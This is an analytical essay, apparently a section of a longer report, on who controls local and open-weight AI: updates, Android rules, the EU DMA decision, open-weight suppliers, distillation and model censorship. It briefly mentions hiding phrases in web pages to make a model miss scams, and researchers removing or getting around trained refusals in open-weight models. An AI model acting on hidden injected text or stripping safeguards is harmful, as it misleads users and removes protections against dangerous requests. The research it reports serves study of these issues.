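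Automatic updates have advantages. If criminals discover that hiding a certain phrase in a web page makes Gemini Nano overlook a scam, Google can correct the model and send the new version to every computer that has the old one. Someone who downloaded an open-weight model in 2024 and forgot about it will never get such a fix.

Silent installation also reaches people who would never install a model themselves. The people most likely to be fooled by a fake banking site are probably among the least likely to set up llama.cpp, and Chrome's scam detection protects them even if they don't know it exists. Google does not publish how many computers have Gemini Nano, but even Hanff's lowest guess, 100 million, is more than 11 times the 8.9 million developers Ollama reports serving. Google may have done more to bring private AI to ordinary people by installing a model without asking than enthusiasts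 have by encouraging people to install one themselves.

The same updates could change what the model refuses to write, or how it summarizes an article about an election, on all those computers within days. There is no sign that Google has used them this way, but outsiders would find it hard to notice if it had. Websites can't find out which version a visitor has, although a computer's owner can look it up on an internal Chrome page. Researchers testing the model for political bias would have to record the version by hand, and Chrome might replace the model halfway through the study.

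Google could give up some of this control and keep most of the benefits. Unlike Apple, which ties new models to operating system updates, Google delivers Chrome's model separately from the browser, so it could let owners postpone a new model and still receive browser fixes. It could also publish a dated list of what each model version changed. Owners who postponed an update would be choosing to accept some risk from flaws in the old model.

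### AICore and apps from outside Google's store

On Android, a system service called AICore stores Gemini Nano, keeps it up to date, and runs it for apps. An app that needs a summary sends the text to AICore and gets the summary back, without ever handling the model's weights. All apps share one copy of the model, as they do on an iPhone.

Android owners who want a different model can install an app that includes or can load one. They have also long been able to install apps from outside Google's store, known as sideloading, which most iPhone owners can't do. But since September 30, 2026, people in Brazil, Indonesia, Singapore and Thailand can install apps in the usual way only if the developers have verified their identities with Google, as Keverenge (2026) reports in *Android's controversial new sideloading rules are officially here*.

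The rules will apply worldwide from January 2027. They cover Google's app store and rivals such as Samsung's Galaxy Store, according to Simons (2026), in *Android’s controversial sideloading rules go global in January*. People can still install an app from an unverified developer through Google's "advanced flow", but this takes several steps and a 24-hour wait.

These rules restrict programs rather than models. Weights are data, so a device owner with a verified runtime app can load weights from anyone into it, including someone who has never dealt with Google. An established company or open-source project should have little trouble getting verified. The burden will fall mainly on developers who need to stay anonymous, such as someone offering an uncensored AI app in a country that punishes people for distributing it.

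The waiting period also has a good justification. A scammer on the phone can rush a frightened person past a warning screen, but keeping up the pressure for a whole day is harder. Someone who wants a local AI app may have to wait only once or twice, which is annoying but bearable.

Google will maintain the list of developers whose apps people can easily install from anywhere, which matters more in the long run. Until now, a developer whom Google removed from its store could move to another store. If Google withdrew a developer's verification, its apps would become harder to install from every store. Android owners would still have more freedom than most iPhone owners, but less than they had before.

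### What the EU requires of Google

Besides a good model, an assistant on a phone needs to be able to detect its wake phrase, read what is on the screen and act in other apps. On Android, Google reserves many of these abilities for its own assistant, Gemini. The Digital Markets Act (DMA), an EU law that limits the power of the largest technology platforms, requires Google to give competitors effective access to the features its operating system controls. In July 2026, the European Commission's *Commission provides guidance to Google for AI interoperability on Android* (2026) announced a binding decision on how Google must do this for AI. The proceedings behind the decision can't lead to a fine, because they specify what the law requires and don't judge whether Google has broken it.

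*Alphabet specification proceedings*, the Commission's explanation of its decision, lists the 11 features. Two are ways to start an assistant, by voice or by holding down the home button. Three cover access to information, including the screen, the microphone and data that apps store on the phone. Three let an assistant act, for example by sending a message or ordering groceries in another app. The last three cover access to the phone's own resources, including on-device models. Google must provide all 11 free of charge, on Android phones from every manufacturer, and to the same standard as for its own services.

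| Date | Stage |
|---|---|
| January 27, 2026 | The Commission opens proceedings |
| April 27, 2026 | It publishes draft measures |
| July 16, 2026 | It adopts the final decision |
| September 29, 2026 | Google confirms that it has appealed |
| May 1, 2027 | Google must start accepting applications from assistants that want the most sensitive features |
| August 1, 2027 | Deadline for most of the measures, in Android 18 |
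| August 1, 2028 | Deadline for letting several assistants listen for their own wake words at once |

Google warned in July that giving outside apps such deep access would weaken Android's security, as Siddiqui (2026) reports in *Rival AI assistants could soon gain full access to Android features*. It has appealed to the EU's General Court on privacy and security grounds, according to Telecompaper's *Google appeals EU orders on AI access and search data*. An appeal does not automatically suspend a Commission decision, so the deadlines stand unless the court intervenes.

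For on-device AI, the most useful measures are the two about models. Other companies' assistants must be able to use Gemini Nano on equal terms with Google's services. Developers must also be able to install their own models, run them under the same conditions as Google's and share them with other apps. Apps that now each bring their own copy of an open-weight model could then share one, as they do with Gemini Nano, and phone owners would have a common model that Google didn't choose.

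How well this works will depend on how Google builds it. The April draft would have let other developers use the same privileged software interfaces as AICore, or equivalent ones. Wolters Kluwer's *Keeping the Gate* (2026), a legal analysis, points out that the final version requires only that they get the same functions, except for those that only internal parts of the operating system can use. Regulators can test a published interface fairly easily, but they will find it harder to prove that a rival's model runs slightly worse than it should.

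### Do users gain control, or just other AI companies?

The July decision lets Google require certification for five of the 11 features. They include automating other apps, reading the data that apps store on the phone and offering suggestions based on what the user is doing. A rival assistant would need most of these to compete with Gemini.

*Keeping the Gate* objects that Google will certify its own competitors. Independent organizations can certify them too, but Google approves those organizations and appoints the body that hears appeals. Google can also temporarily suspend an assistant if it has consistent evidence of serious harm to users. The Commission requires the conditions to be objective and gives Google four weeks to assess each application. But some conditions, such as being "adequately hardened against key agentic risks", are vague enough that a company could use them to delay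 a competitor.

Someone needs to check these assistants, because one that can read messages and place orders could do a lot of damage if criminals took it over. *Keeping the Gate* suggests that the Commission may have given Google more discretion than it gave Apple in an earlier case because AI agents are riskier than the headphones and other accessories in that case. That risk justifies certification, but it doesn't justify letting Google run it. A certifier appointed by the Commission could apply the same security tests and would have no assistant of its own to protect.

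Certification will probably favor large companies. *Artificial-intelligence competition in Europe* (2026), a working paper from the think tank Bruegel, praised the April draft for opening Android to "qualifying rival providers". Under the final decision, an assistant may have to show "advanced reasoning capabilities", and its developer may have to keep up with new security threats and maintain formal processes for dealing with them. OpenAI can easily meet both requirements, but a volunteer project built around a 4-billion-parameter model might fail both, even if it ran entirely on the phone.

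Large companies also have the most to gain. About 60% of mobile users in the EU have Android phones, and AI companies see those phones as their main way to reach the public, according to TechSpot's *The EU is forcing Google to give rival AI assistants the same access*. Phone manufacturers may still sell the position of default assistant, so the richest companies will be able to buy it.

The decision doesn't require rival assistants to run on the device. A user could replace Gemini with a cloud chatbot and let it follow what appears on their screen throughout the day. They would have to consent, but they would be trading one large company for another and might have less privacy.

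Even so, users would gain abilities they don't have now, such as making ChatGPT their preferred assistant and summoning it by voice (Sood, 2026, *Google is pushing back against opening up Android AI and Search*). If Gemini became worse or more intrusive, people could leave it without giving up those abilities or buying another phone. Google would therefore have a reason to treat them better, even if the only alternatives came from other large companies.

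The two measures on models could spread control further, because neither is among the five features for which Google may require certification. A university or small company could offer a shared open-weight model for any app to use without first convincing Google that it had built an advanced assistant. It would still need to verify its identity to distribute its app easily. Phone owners outside the EU will get the same option only if Google decides to offer it.

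## Open-weight releases and the companies behind them

People who don't want Apple's or Google's built-in model need one that somebody else has trained and published, because hardly any of them could train their own. Most open-weight models that run on home computers come from large companies that earn their money in other ways, such as Alibaba from online shopping and Meta from advertising, and these companies can stop publishing models whenever they like.

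The first model that llama.cpp ran came from Meta's Llama family, which began in February 2023. Google publishes its Gemma models alongside the closed Gemini, and OpenAI released GPT-OSS while continuing to sell ChatGPT. The main Chinese publishers of open-weight models are Alibaba (Qwen), DeepSeek, Moonshot AI (Kimi) and Zhipu AI (GLM).

| Model | Developer | Released | Parameters | Weights at 4 bits |
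|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | DeepSeek | December 2024 | 671 billion | 336 GB |
| GPT-OSS-120B | OpenAI | August 2025 | about 120 billion | 60 GB |
| Qwen, 35B version | Alibaba | February 2026 | 35 billion | 17.5 GB |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot AI | July 2026 | 2.8 trillion | 1,400 GB |
| Muse Glimmer | Meta | August 2026 | 30 billion | 15 GB |
| Muse Spark Open | Meta | October 2026 | 816 billion | 408 GB |

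Only Qwen and Muse Glimmer would fit on a home computer with 32 GB of memory. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) describes running the largest Meta model "on your desktop", but the setup was two linked Apple computers with up to 512 GB of memory each. If each cost $8,549, the price Haldar gave for an Apple computer with that much memory, the pair would cost about $17,000.

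Chinese companies have led open-weight AI for most of 2026. The American company Reflection announced its model Beam the same week as Muse Spark Open. Without these two models, more than 20 Chinese open-weight models would have been better than the best Western one, according to *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed* (Lambert, 2026). Muse Spark Open roughly halved the gap between the best American and Chinese open-weight models but was still behind Kimi K3, which was three months older.

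### Who gets the downloads

*Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed record of who supplies open models. The researchers analyzed 2.2 billion downloads of 851,000 models from Hugging Face between June 2020 and August 2025. Several of them work for Hugging Face, which gave them access to logs that outsiders can't see.

Raw download counts are misleading because automated software keeps fetching old models that nobody uses. The researchers counted at most one download per user per day and left out models with fewer than 200 downloads. For their main results, they also excluded downloads of models more than a year old.

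To measure concentration, they used the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, which economists calculate by squaring each supplier's market share and adding up the results:

HHI = s₁² + s₂² + s₃² + …

The index would be 0.1 if ten developers each had 10% of downloads, about 0.33 if one had 55% and the other nine had 5% each, and 1 if one had all of them.

Before late 2022, Google, Meta and OpenAI together had 40 to 60% of model downloads. Then the image generator Stable Diffusion came out with open weights, and thousands of people made their own versions of it. The share of downloads going to developers outside the top 20 rose from 20% to more than 50%. Between 2022 and 2025, companies' share of downloads fell from 69% to 37%, while the share going to people with no listed affiliation rose from 17% to 39%.

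In 2025 concentration started to rise again. DeepSeek and Qwen received 14% of all downloads of models created in the year to August. Chinese developers together reached 17.1%, passing American developers at 15.8%. Longpre and colleagues suggest that open AI may move in cycles, in which a new technique lets many people enter the field and a few then pull ahead.

These numbers are weaker evidence of decentralization for local chatbots than for AI models in general. Models that generate text made up only about a fifth of downloads in 2025, and the median downloaded model had 406 million parameters, about a tenth as many as Qwen3-4B. Much of the growth among small developers was in tools for making images. Someone who trains an adapter to imitate watercolors gains some power over image generation but is no closer to being able to train a language model.

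Many popular suppliers also don't train models. The largest share of recent downloads, 16.4%, went to the LM Studio community, which converts and compresses other people's models. The researchers partly corrected for this by crediting each adapted model to whoever made the original when they tracked developers' shares over time. Small developers' share still passed 50%, so repackaging doesn't explain the whole change.

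The models people download have also become less open. In 2022, 79% of downloads were of models whose developers had made their training data available, but by 2025 the figure was about 39%. Without the data, outsiders can't tell what a developer left out of it.

### Meta's retreat and return

Meta's record shows how quickly a company can change its mind about publishing weights. Nolan (2026) explains in *Meta launches new open-weight AI models* that Llama earned Meta less than closed models earned its rivals, but gave the company influence over what other developers built. Meta always kept some control over Llama. It made people accept conditions before downloading the model and required products that used it to display the model's name.

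Jamison and Yu (2026), in *Competing for the Future of AI*, estimated what companies gain from openness. In their model, which they fitted to data from Hugging Face, a company first decides how open to make its AI, and other developers then decide whose AI to build on. They found that the short-term benefits of openness covered less than half of its costs. A company that chooses openness must therefore expect later benefits, and it may stop publishing if those expectations change.

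Meta did stop releasing open weights, but only briefly. In April 2026 it released Muse Spark, its first AI model without open weights, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Muse Spark is its first frontier model*. In August Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, published an essay in which he called concentration the biggest risk from AI (Chan and Ortutay, 2026, *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk*). Meta released Muse Glimmer alongside the essay and promised to release the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, then its most advanced model on the market.

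Meta kept that promise in October, but by then it had better models. Muse Spark 1.3 had come out at the start of September, and Meta would not say whether it would publish the weights (Constantin, 2026, *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic*). A few days before Muse Spark Open, Meta announced the more powerful Muse Wonder, which it intends to keep closed. Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's AI work, gave security and performance as the reasons (Kitson, 2026, *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*).

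Meta stopped publishing the weights of its strongest models in April 2026 and has not resumed, although it now publishes the weights of other strong models. Device owners got Muse Spark 1.2 about two months after Meta's customers did, which is a short wait. There is also a decent argument for holding back the newest model, since Meta can't withdraw published weights if somebody finds a dangerous use for them.

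But this policy also suits Meta commercially. The company can sell its best model while the open one attracts developers and political support. Constellation Research's *Meta releases open weight Muse Glimmer model* says Meta returned to open weights because customers were paying more for AI and wanted control over their models. If that is right, customer demand may keep Meta releasing open weights for longer than Zuckerberg's principles would.

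Muse Spark Open has a stricter license than Muse Glimmer, which uses the permissive Apache 2.0. Developers can adapt Muse Spark Open or include it in their software for free, but their products must carry a "Built with Muse Spark Open" label. Riley (2026) reports in *Meta releases 816B-parameter Muse Spark Open for coding and agent work* that they can't use it for military purposes or critical infrastructure. Large companies that sell access to the model need a separate agreement with Meta. Riley puts the threshold at $20 million in revenue over 12 months, while Lambert puts it at $20 million a month.

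These terms mainly affect companies that host the model for others, rather than people who run it at home. Most people who use a model of this size will have to rely on one of those companies. Competition among hosts keeps large open models cheap, and Meta can weaken it by asking the biggest hosts for a share of their revenue. Lambert notes that Moonshot AI and others have similar terms. The terms are untested in court, and Lambert expects many developers to ignore them.

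### If the supplier stops publishing

If Alibaba stopped publishing new Qwen models tomorrow, everyone who had already downloaded one could keep using it unchanged. Its license would still allow the same uses, and people could keep sharing copies.

The model would become outdated, though, because its training data would not cover later events. Its owner could paste in recent articles or connect it to a search engine. Volunteers could train it further for particular jobs, but making it more capable in general would be much harder because Alibaba would still have the training data and the computers.

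It is harder for outsiders to take over development of an open-weight model such as Qwen than of a program such as llama.cpp. People who copy Qwen get the finished model but not the means to make the next one, whereas a copy of llama.cpp gives programmers everything its maintainers had.

People who kept using an old model would miss large improvements within a few years. In the Stanford study, the best local model of 2025 answered about three times as many questions as the best one of 2023.

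Competition among publishers is the best protection against a company ending its open releases. As long as several companies publish weights, any one of them can stop without doing much harm. When Meta closed its models in April 2026, Llama users could move to Qwen, DeepSeek, Gemma or GPT-OSS. Switching would require some retesting, but the new model might well be better.

The danger is that several companies might stop releasing open models at the same time. Companies that release models to win market share may all start charging once they have it. Governments could also intervene. *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions* suggests that Chinese industrial policy supports the country's open models, but notes that outsiders probably can't tell how much. If it does, a policy change in Beijing could affect four of the main model families that people now download (Qwen, DeepSeek, Kimi and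 GLM) at once.

Users in some countries may already be reluctant to depend on Chinese models. Lambert observes that Western open-weight models attract far more users than Chinese ones of similar size and ability, even when the Chinese models come out first. A company that won't use Chinese AI has far fewer open-weight models to choose from.

### Small models need large teachers

Meta trained Muse Glimmer by distilling the larger Muse Spark, whose weights were closed at the time. Apple did something similar with help from Google's frontier models. So much of the ability of a model that runs entirely on a laptop may come from another model that the laptop's owner has never been allowed to download.

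A company that owns a large model can distill it as often as it likes. Anyone else who wants to distill a closed model has to send it questions through the paid service and train their own model on the answers. OpenAI's terms of use forbid customers to develop competing models this way. OpenAI and Anthropic have also lobbied the US government for help against large-scale distillation, according to Ars Technica's *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot* (2026).

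Frontier companies have a reasonable complaint, because they pay for many experiments that fail, and a competitor that trains on their models' answers benefits from that spending without sharing the cost. *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions* argues that if the distillation accusations are true, open models are "largely hitchhiking on bills paid by the closed camp". A defender of open models could reply that frontier companies trained their own models on text that other people wrote, often without asking. Either way, if open models depend on copying closed ones, they make the frontier companies' work more widely available but don't replace those companies.

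Copying is also becoming less effective. When chatbots mostly answered questions, a student model could learn from the teacher's complete answers. Agents learn largely through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times in a simulated workplace and gets a reward for success. *What comes next with open models* points out that the simulated workplaces and the instructions for using them are now the valuable part, and that companies can easily hide them. This leaves competitors with only the agent's finished work to copy from.

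The largest open-weight models have a role in local AI even though almost nobody can run them at home. A university with a few data-center machines could use Kimi K3 as a teacher to train a model that fits on a phone. It could also record the probabilities the teacher assigns to each possible next word, which closed services usually reveal only in part or not at all. Open teachers would let small models keep improving even if every frontier company stopped others from copying its models.

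Licenses can still restrict how developers use open-weight models. According to Lambert, the conditions on Muse Spark Open also apply to the model's output and to models derived from it, so it is unclear whether developers can safely train on its answers. For people who want to make new local models, a slightly weaker teacher model with a permissive license may be more useful than Meta's best open weights.

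### Nobody can recall a download

On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models. Customers got them back on July 1, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). Anthropic couldn't have protected its customers from losing access, because the models ran on servers it controlled and the government could give it orders.

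The government could not have done the same to a downloaded model. It could have told the developer to remove the weights from websites, and even banned people from using them. But the files would have kept working, and officials would have had to find thousands of owners in many countries. A business that has just lost its main AI tool is much better off with a model some months behind the frontier than with none.

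This protection covers only people who have the weights and a machine that can run them. Someone who uses Muse Spark Open through an American hosting company could lose access as suddenly as Anthropic's customers did, although a host in another country might accept them as a customer. The protection also doesn't cover unreleased models, and a government that can't recall published weights may try harder to stop companies from publishing new ones.

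Developers can't recall a flawed model either. If Muse Spark Open unexpectedly helps criminals, Meta can publish a safer version, but it can't make anybody use it. Meta gave the model extra safety training before release because people would run it without the filters Meta uses on its own services. The permanence of a release protects dishonest owners as well as honest ones from a government, and nobody has found a way to protect only the honest ones.

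### Do open models keep prices down?

Customers of AI companies may benefit from open models without downloading one, if these cheaper alternatives keep closed providers' prices down. Frank Nagle of MIT and Daniel Yue of the Georgia Institute of Technology compared the use of open and closed models in data from OpenRouter.

Nagle and Yue found that open models reached about 90% of closed models' performance at release and cost 87% less to run, MIT Sloan reports. Yet closed models processed nearly 80% of the text. Nagle and Yue then looked at cases where people used a closed model although an open one was cheaper and scored better on the available measures. If those customers had switched, average prices would have fallen by more than 70%. Extrapolated to the whole market, the savings would have been $24.8 billion in 2025.

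That total is an estimate of what customers could have saved by switching, and it is probably too high. Test scores don't measure everything people pay for, such as reliability on long tasks, and switching takes work. Nagle and Yue suggest that the effort and expense of switching, brand loyalty and a lack of information may explain why so few customers moved. If anything, their results show that closed providers could charge far more than open competitors and keep most of their customers. They don't show that open models had made closed ones cheaper.

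Many developers on OpenRouter have since changed their minds. By mid-2026, open-weight models produced 69.1% of the text that the investor's blog post *The Thriving Ecosystem of Open Models* could attribute to either open or closed models. Providers now have much better reason to expect customers to leave if prices rise.

Shares of text are not shares of money, however. If open models still cost 87% less, a customer would pay 13 cents for output that costs a dollar from a closed model. Then spending on each kind of model would be:

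open: 69.1 × 0.13 ≈ 9.0

closed: 30.9 × 1 = 30.9

Open models would account for about 23% of the spending (9.0 ÷ 39.9), up from about 3% by the same calculation when closed models had 80% of the text. Closed providers would still collect more than three-quarters of the money.

OpenRouter's customers are also a poor sample of AI users. They are developers who chose a service built for switching between models, so they are more likely to switch than the average company. Longpre and colleagues decided against using OpenRouter's data, partly because they overrepresent models that customers can't get directly elsewhere. Nearly all this text came from data centers. Open weights can hold down the price of hosted AI even if no one runs a model at home, because any hosting company can offer the same model at a lower price.

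No comparable study has measured how much easy work cloud providers lose to local models, which cost only electricity to run once the user owns the machine.

### Training on many small machines

Owners would depend less on the decisions of Alibaba and Meta if they could pool their computers and train a model themselves. Several groups have tried versions of this, and the main difficulty is communication between the computers.

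During ordinary training, a model makes a guess, and the computer then works backward through its layers to calculate how each weight should change. Machines that hold different layers must exchange data at every step, so data centers connect their chips with very fast links. Home internet connections are thousands of times slower.

One solution is to give every participant a copy of the whole model. Each trains it separately for a while, and the participants then combine their changes. INTELLECT-1, a 10-billion-parameter model from 2024, used this approach, but its participants contributed data-center machines. The method suits home computers badly because of the amount of data that each participant has to send:

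upload time = number of parameters × bits per parameter ÷ upload speed

Sending a full update of a 4-billion-parameter model would take about 53 minutes at 16 bits per parameter and 20 megabits a second. For a model the size of Muse Spark Open, it would take more than seven days. Compression can greatly reduce these times, but each participant would still need enough memory to train the whole model.

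Toth and Oprisa (2026), in *Decentralised AI Training and Inference with BlockTrain*, describe a way around the memory problem:

1. They divide the model into blocks of a few layers each.
2. They give every block its own exercise: reconstructing the correct text from a version scrambled with random noise. Different blocks practice on different amounts of noise.
3. Each participant trains one block without needing the others, then sends its changes to a coordinator.
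4. The coordinator averages the changes from everyone working on the same block and reassembles the model.
5. To write text, the model starts from pure noise and passes it through the blocks, which clean it up step by step.

A participant needs only a few gigabytes of graphics memory. In the developers' best test, the model predicted the next character almost as well as one trained in the normal way. Its uncertainty was about the same as in a choice among 3.9 equally likely characters, compared with 3.7 for the normally trained model.

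That test ran on a single graphics processor, however. When the developers trained over the public internet with three machines, the uncertainty was equivalent to about 6.1 characters. Participants who send their changes late also cause problems. In a simulation of slow connections, waiting for 86% of the changes gave nearly the same quality as waiting for all of them on fast connections, but took almost five times as long. When only 22% arrived in time, the model was clearly worse.

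The models were also tiny. Their dimensions imply roughly 40 million parameters, about a hundredth as many as Qwen3-4B and a seventy-thousandth as many as Kimi K3. Toth and Oprisa also ran a design with 75.8 billion parameters across three machines, but this test measured output speed and involved no useful training. BlockTrain shows that participants can train separate parts of a model and combine them, but it is far from showing that volunteers could produce a competitive model.

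Lee and colleagues cite research arguing that open models can't give people a meaningful say in AI while a few firms own the computers needed for training. Pooling home computers would address the ownership problem, but even a successful project would need its participants to agree on how to govern it, including who chooses the training text, decides which changes to accept and releases the result.

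For now, volunteers can do more by improving models that companies have published than by training new ones from scratch. Some projects already distribute reinforcement learning, in which many machines can attempt tasks independently and send back only the results, so they need to communicate much less than they would when training from scratch. But this method starts from a company's weights, so volunteers can more easily keep an abandoned model useful than replace the company that made it.

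### Publicly funded models

Governments could pay for training directly. Two Swiss universities and the national supercomputing center released the model Apertus in 2025, in versions with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. They published the training data and methods as well as the weights, so another institution with enough computing power could rebuild the model or continue the work.

Longpre and colleagues found that universities have held a steady share of about 9% of Hugging Face downloads since 2022, and nonprofits about 5%. Those figures include small research models of every kind, so they are weak evidence of whether universities could replace Alibaba as a source of chatbots.

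A public model for home computers could be less capable than frontier models, as long as it was good enough for people to fall back on if companies stopped publishing their weights. An 8-billion-parameter model costs far less to train than one with trillions of parameters. Funding a new version every year or two would be harder, because a public model becomes outdated as fast as a private one.

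## Who decides what a local model says

Whoever trains a model decides much of what it will say. Those decisions become part of the weights, so they still shape the model's answers when someone downloads it and runs it offline.

Researchers have studied this most closely in Chinese open-weight models. The Chinese government expects AI services to avoid the political topics it censors, and anyone abroad can download the models and test them. In *R1dacted*, Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) asked the published version of DeepSeek's R1 about the history of Taiwan's independence movement. R1 normally writes out its reasoning before it answers, but this time it skipped the reasoning and replied that Taiwan had always been "an inalienable part of China's sacred territory".

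### What R1 won't discuss

The researchers drew 96 categories of topics from an archive of articles that had disappeared from the Chinese internet. GPT-4.1 wrote 30 questions for each. An answer counted as censored if R1 skipped its reasoning and either refused or gave a stock statement in China's favor. R1 censored every question in 66 categories and more than 90% of the questions in another 20. The lowest rate was two-thirds, for questions about the Great Leap Forward, the economic campaign that led to a famine around 1960.

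Most people rarely ask about politically sensitive topics, but an investor with no interest in politics could still run into the censorship. *Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?* (2026) tested eight models from Chinese providers on questions about company reports, and only 18 of 23,736 attempts ended in a refusal. But all three DeepSeek models in the test refused the same five questions about Kweichow Moutai, a state-owned company whose annual report quotes a speech by Xi Jinping.

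Naseh and colleagues also collected 10,030 English questions, mostly from Reddit and Twitter, that R1 censored and three American models did not flag as harmful. When the questions were translated, R1 censored 99.6% of them in Chinese, 81% in Korean and 61% in Farsi, so a Farsi speaker would get more uncensored answers to these questions than an English speaker using the same copy of the model. The researchers then asked other models the English questions.

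| Model | Where it ran | Share of answers censored |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | From the published weights | 100%, because the researchers kept only questions it censored |
| DeepSeek V3 | Microsoft's cloud | 13.4% |
| Six smaller models distilled from R1 | From the published weights | 0.15 to 0.30% |
| Alibaba's QwQ-32B | From the published weights | 0.13%, counting clear refusals only |

R1 has 671 billion parameters, so hardly anyone runs it at home. The distilled versions fit on home computers, and they learned R1's way of reasoning but very little of its censorship. *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* (2025) searched the 70-billion-parameter distilled version for subjects it avoids and still found refusals in which the model broke off its reasoning almost immediately.

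DeepSeek could easily have passed on more censorship. Naseh and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on a set of 1,000 examples plus 30 censored answers about Taiwan, and it then gave censored answers to 191 of 200 new questions about Taiwan. Its mathematics and science scores were about the same as without the 30 answers, so someone who picked the model for its test scores would not have known about the censorship.

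### The filter that stays on the server

Running a model at home removes some censorship. QwQ-32B clearly refused only 13 of 10,030 questions when researchers ran it themselves, but Alibaba's web version of the same model was much stricter. A company that hosts a model can screen questions and answers with separate software that isn't included with the downloaded weights.

DeepSeek's own service seems to have worked this way in early 2025. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) sent it 646 sensitive topics, nearly all in Chinese. For some, the service returned the error message "Content Exists Risk" instead of an answer. For others, R1's reasoning included points that its answer left out.

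This is the best evidence that local AI reduces control over content. People who run a model locally avoid every filter outside the weights, and nobody can tighten the censorship in a copy they already have.

### False answers

QwQ's low refusal rate doesn't show that the answers it gave were true. In *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026) looked for falsehoods in the answers of two newer Alibaba models, with 32 billion and 8 billion parameters. They started with 960 questions on 12 sensitive topics and kept the 100 that the larger model answered least accurately. To decide what was true, they collected facts that OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini stated repeatedly and had a Google model check them.

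When asked how policies in Xinjiang had affected Uyghur culture, the larger model usually gave false answers, for example that the Chinese government had always protected that culture. Occasionally it described the restrictions accurately, so the information is in its weights, but later training by DeepSeek and Alibaba makes the model less likely to state it.

Because the researchers chose questions the model got wrong, their results don't show how often it misleads people overall. But a false answer can do more harm than a refusal, because a user who gets a refusal knows to look elsewhere.

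### Slant in American models

There is less evidence on American models, partly because of how researchers look for bias. Naseh and colleagues counted something as R1's own censorship only if American models did not refuse it too, and Casademunt and colleagues took their facts from an American model. Both choices make sense in a study of Chinese censorship, but neither study could have detected a bias that American models share.

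American models refuse some political questions. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) found that GPT-4.1 refused 3.9% of prompts on social issues and GPT-5 refused 1.2%. Those figures come from hosted models, and they don't measure slant in the answers the models gave.

*InfoOps Bench* (2026) compared how often 19 models complied with requests involving different political claims. Claude Opus 5 complied with 83% of requests critical of China but only 70% of benign ones. The study attributes the lower figure to general caution about politics. A Chinese critic could reply that a model more willing to criticize China than to discuss harmless politics has its own slant.

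The closest comparison of open-weight models is *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026), which searched for patterns of internal activity that one model has and another lacks. It found a pattern aligned with Chinese government positions in DeepSeek and Qwen models, and one associated with American exceptionalism in Meta's Llama. These patterns may affect few answers, and nobody has shown an American model reciting official statements as R1 does. Still, someone who switches from Qwen to Llama exchanges one developer's judgment for another's.

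### What an owner can change

The easiest remedy is to use more than one model. Someone with a Chinese and an American model on the same laptop can ask both the same sensitive question, and the second model takes up only a few gigabytes of storage. If the answers differ, the owner knows to check.

Owners can also write their own system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before each conversation. In a hosted chatbot, the company writes most of these. Casademunt and colleagues tried telling the Qwen models to be completely honest, but several other techniques were more reliable. Further training on examples of honesty about unrelated subjects worked better, though no technique eliminated the falsehoods. When asked whether a reply they had just given was false, the models classified it nearly as well as an uncensored model did. An owner can use this check without training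 the model further, but only if they think to question the reply.

Retraining is more thorough. Perplexity, an American AI search company, identified about 300 censored topics and trained R1 further on 40,000 prompts about them in several languages. It named the result R1-1776, after the year of American independence, and published the weights. R1-1776 censored none of the 10,030 questions, and Perplexity reported that it reasoned as well as R1.

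But the retrained model may have become less accurate on these subjects. Researchers have found ways to remove or get around trained refusals in open-weight models, and Naseh and colleagues used one of them to get full answers from the original R1. They then compared the two models' answers to 600 questions. GPT-4.1 judged the original more accurate 58% of the time, and OpenAI's o3 62.5% of the time. In one answer, R1-1776 wrongly described the dissident Qin Yongmin as a student leader in the 1989 Tiananmen protests. Removing or getting around refusals can recover suppressed facts, but it can also remove protections against dangerous requests.

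This evidence is modest because the judges were language models and the researchers were comparing Perplexity's work with their own technique. But it is plausible that training a model to answer freely about a subject also makes it more likely to make things up.

*Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* found that a 70-billion-parameter version of R1-1776 resisted censorship before quantization but afterward gave some refusals in line with Chinese government positions. Most home users have to quantize a model that large to run it, so they can't assume that a test of the unquantized version applies to their copy.

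Retraining a model of R1's size costs more than most universities can afford, but only one organization has to pay for it because everyone else can download the result. Those who use the retrained model then depend on that organization's view of what an uncensored answer looks like.

### Who would notice?

Few people run their own models, and probably only a small fraction of them have ever retrained one. Many more could download a different model, but they would need a reason to switch. R1's stock statements about Taiwan are easy to recognize, but it is hard to notice when a summary of a less famous dispute leaves out one side's best argument, especially for someone who doesn't know the subject. People who use an app built on a local model may not even know which model it contains.

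Open-weight models are easier for outsiders to check than built-in ones. Researchers can test the same file that everyone else has and publish what they find, and a newspaper or a school can act on their results without repeating the work. Apple's license forbids reverse engineering its models, so outsiders can test the answers but can't legally take a model apart to find the source of a bias.

### Apple Intelligence in China

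Governments can control what local AI says through the companies that make the devices. Caixin's *China Clears Mobile AI Models, Paving Way for Apple Intelligence* (2026) reports that China's internet regulator gave its first approvals to AI models made for smartphones on July 15, 2026. The seven approved services came from five Chinese manufacturers, Samsung and Apple.

China's political test for AI models requires companies to test a chatbot with 2,000 questions before launch and update the questions at least once a month, according to 9to5Mac's *Apple Intelligence will be tested with 2,000 questions it must not answer* (2025), which relays reporting by The Wall Street Journal. The chatbot must refuse at least 95% of prompts meant to produce subversive or discriminatory answers. Retraining the weights on millions of phones every month is hard, so this rule favors a separate filter that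 a company can update quickly.

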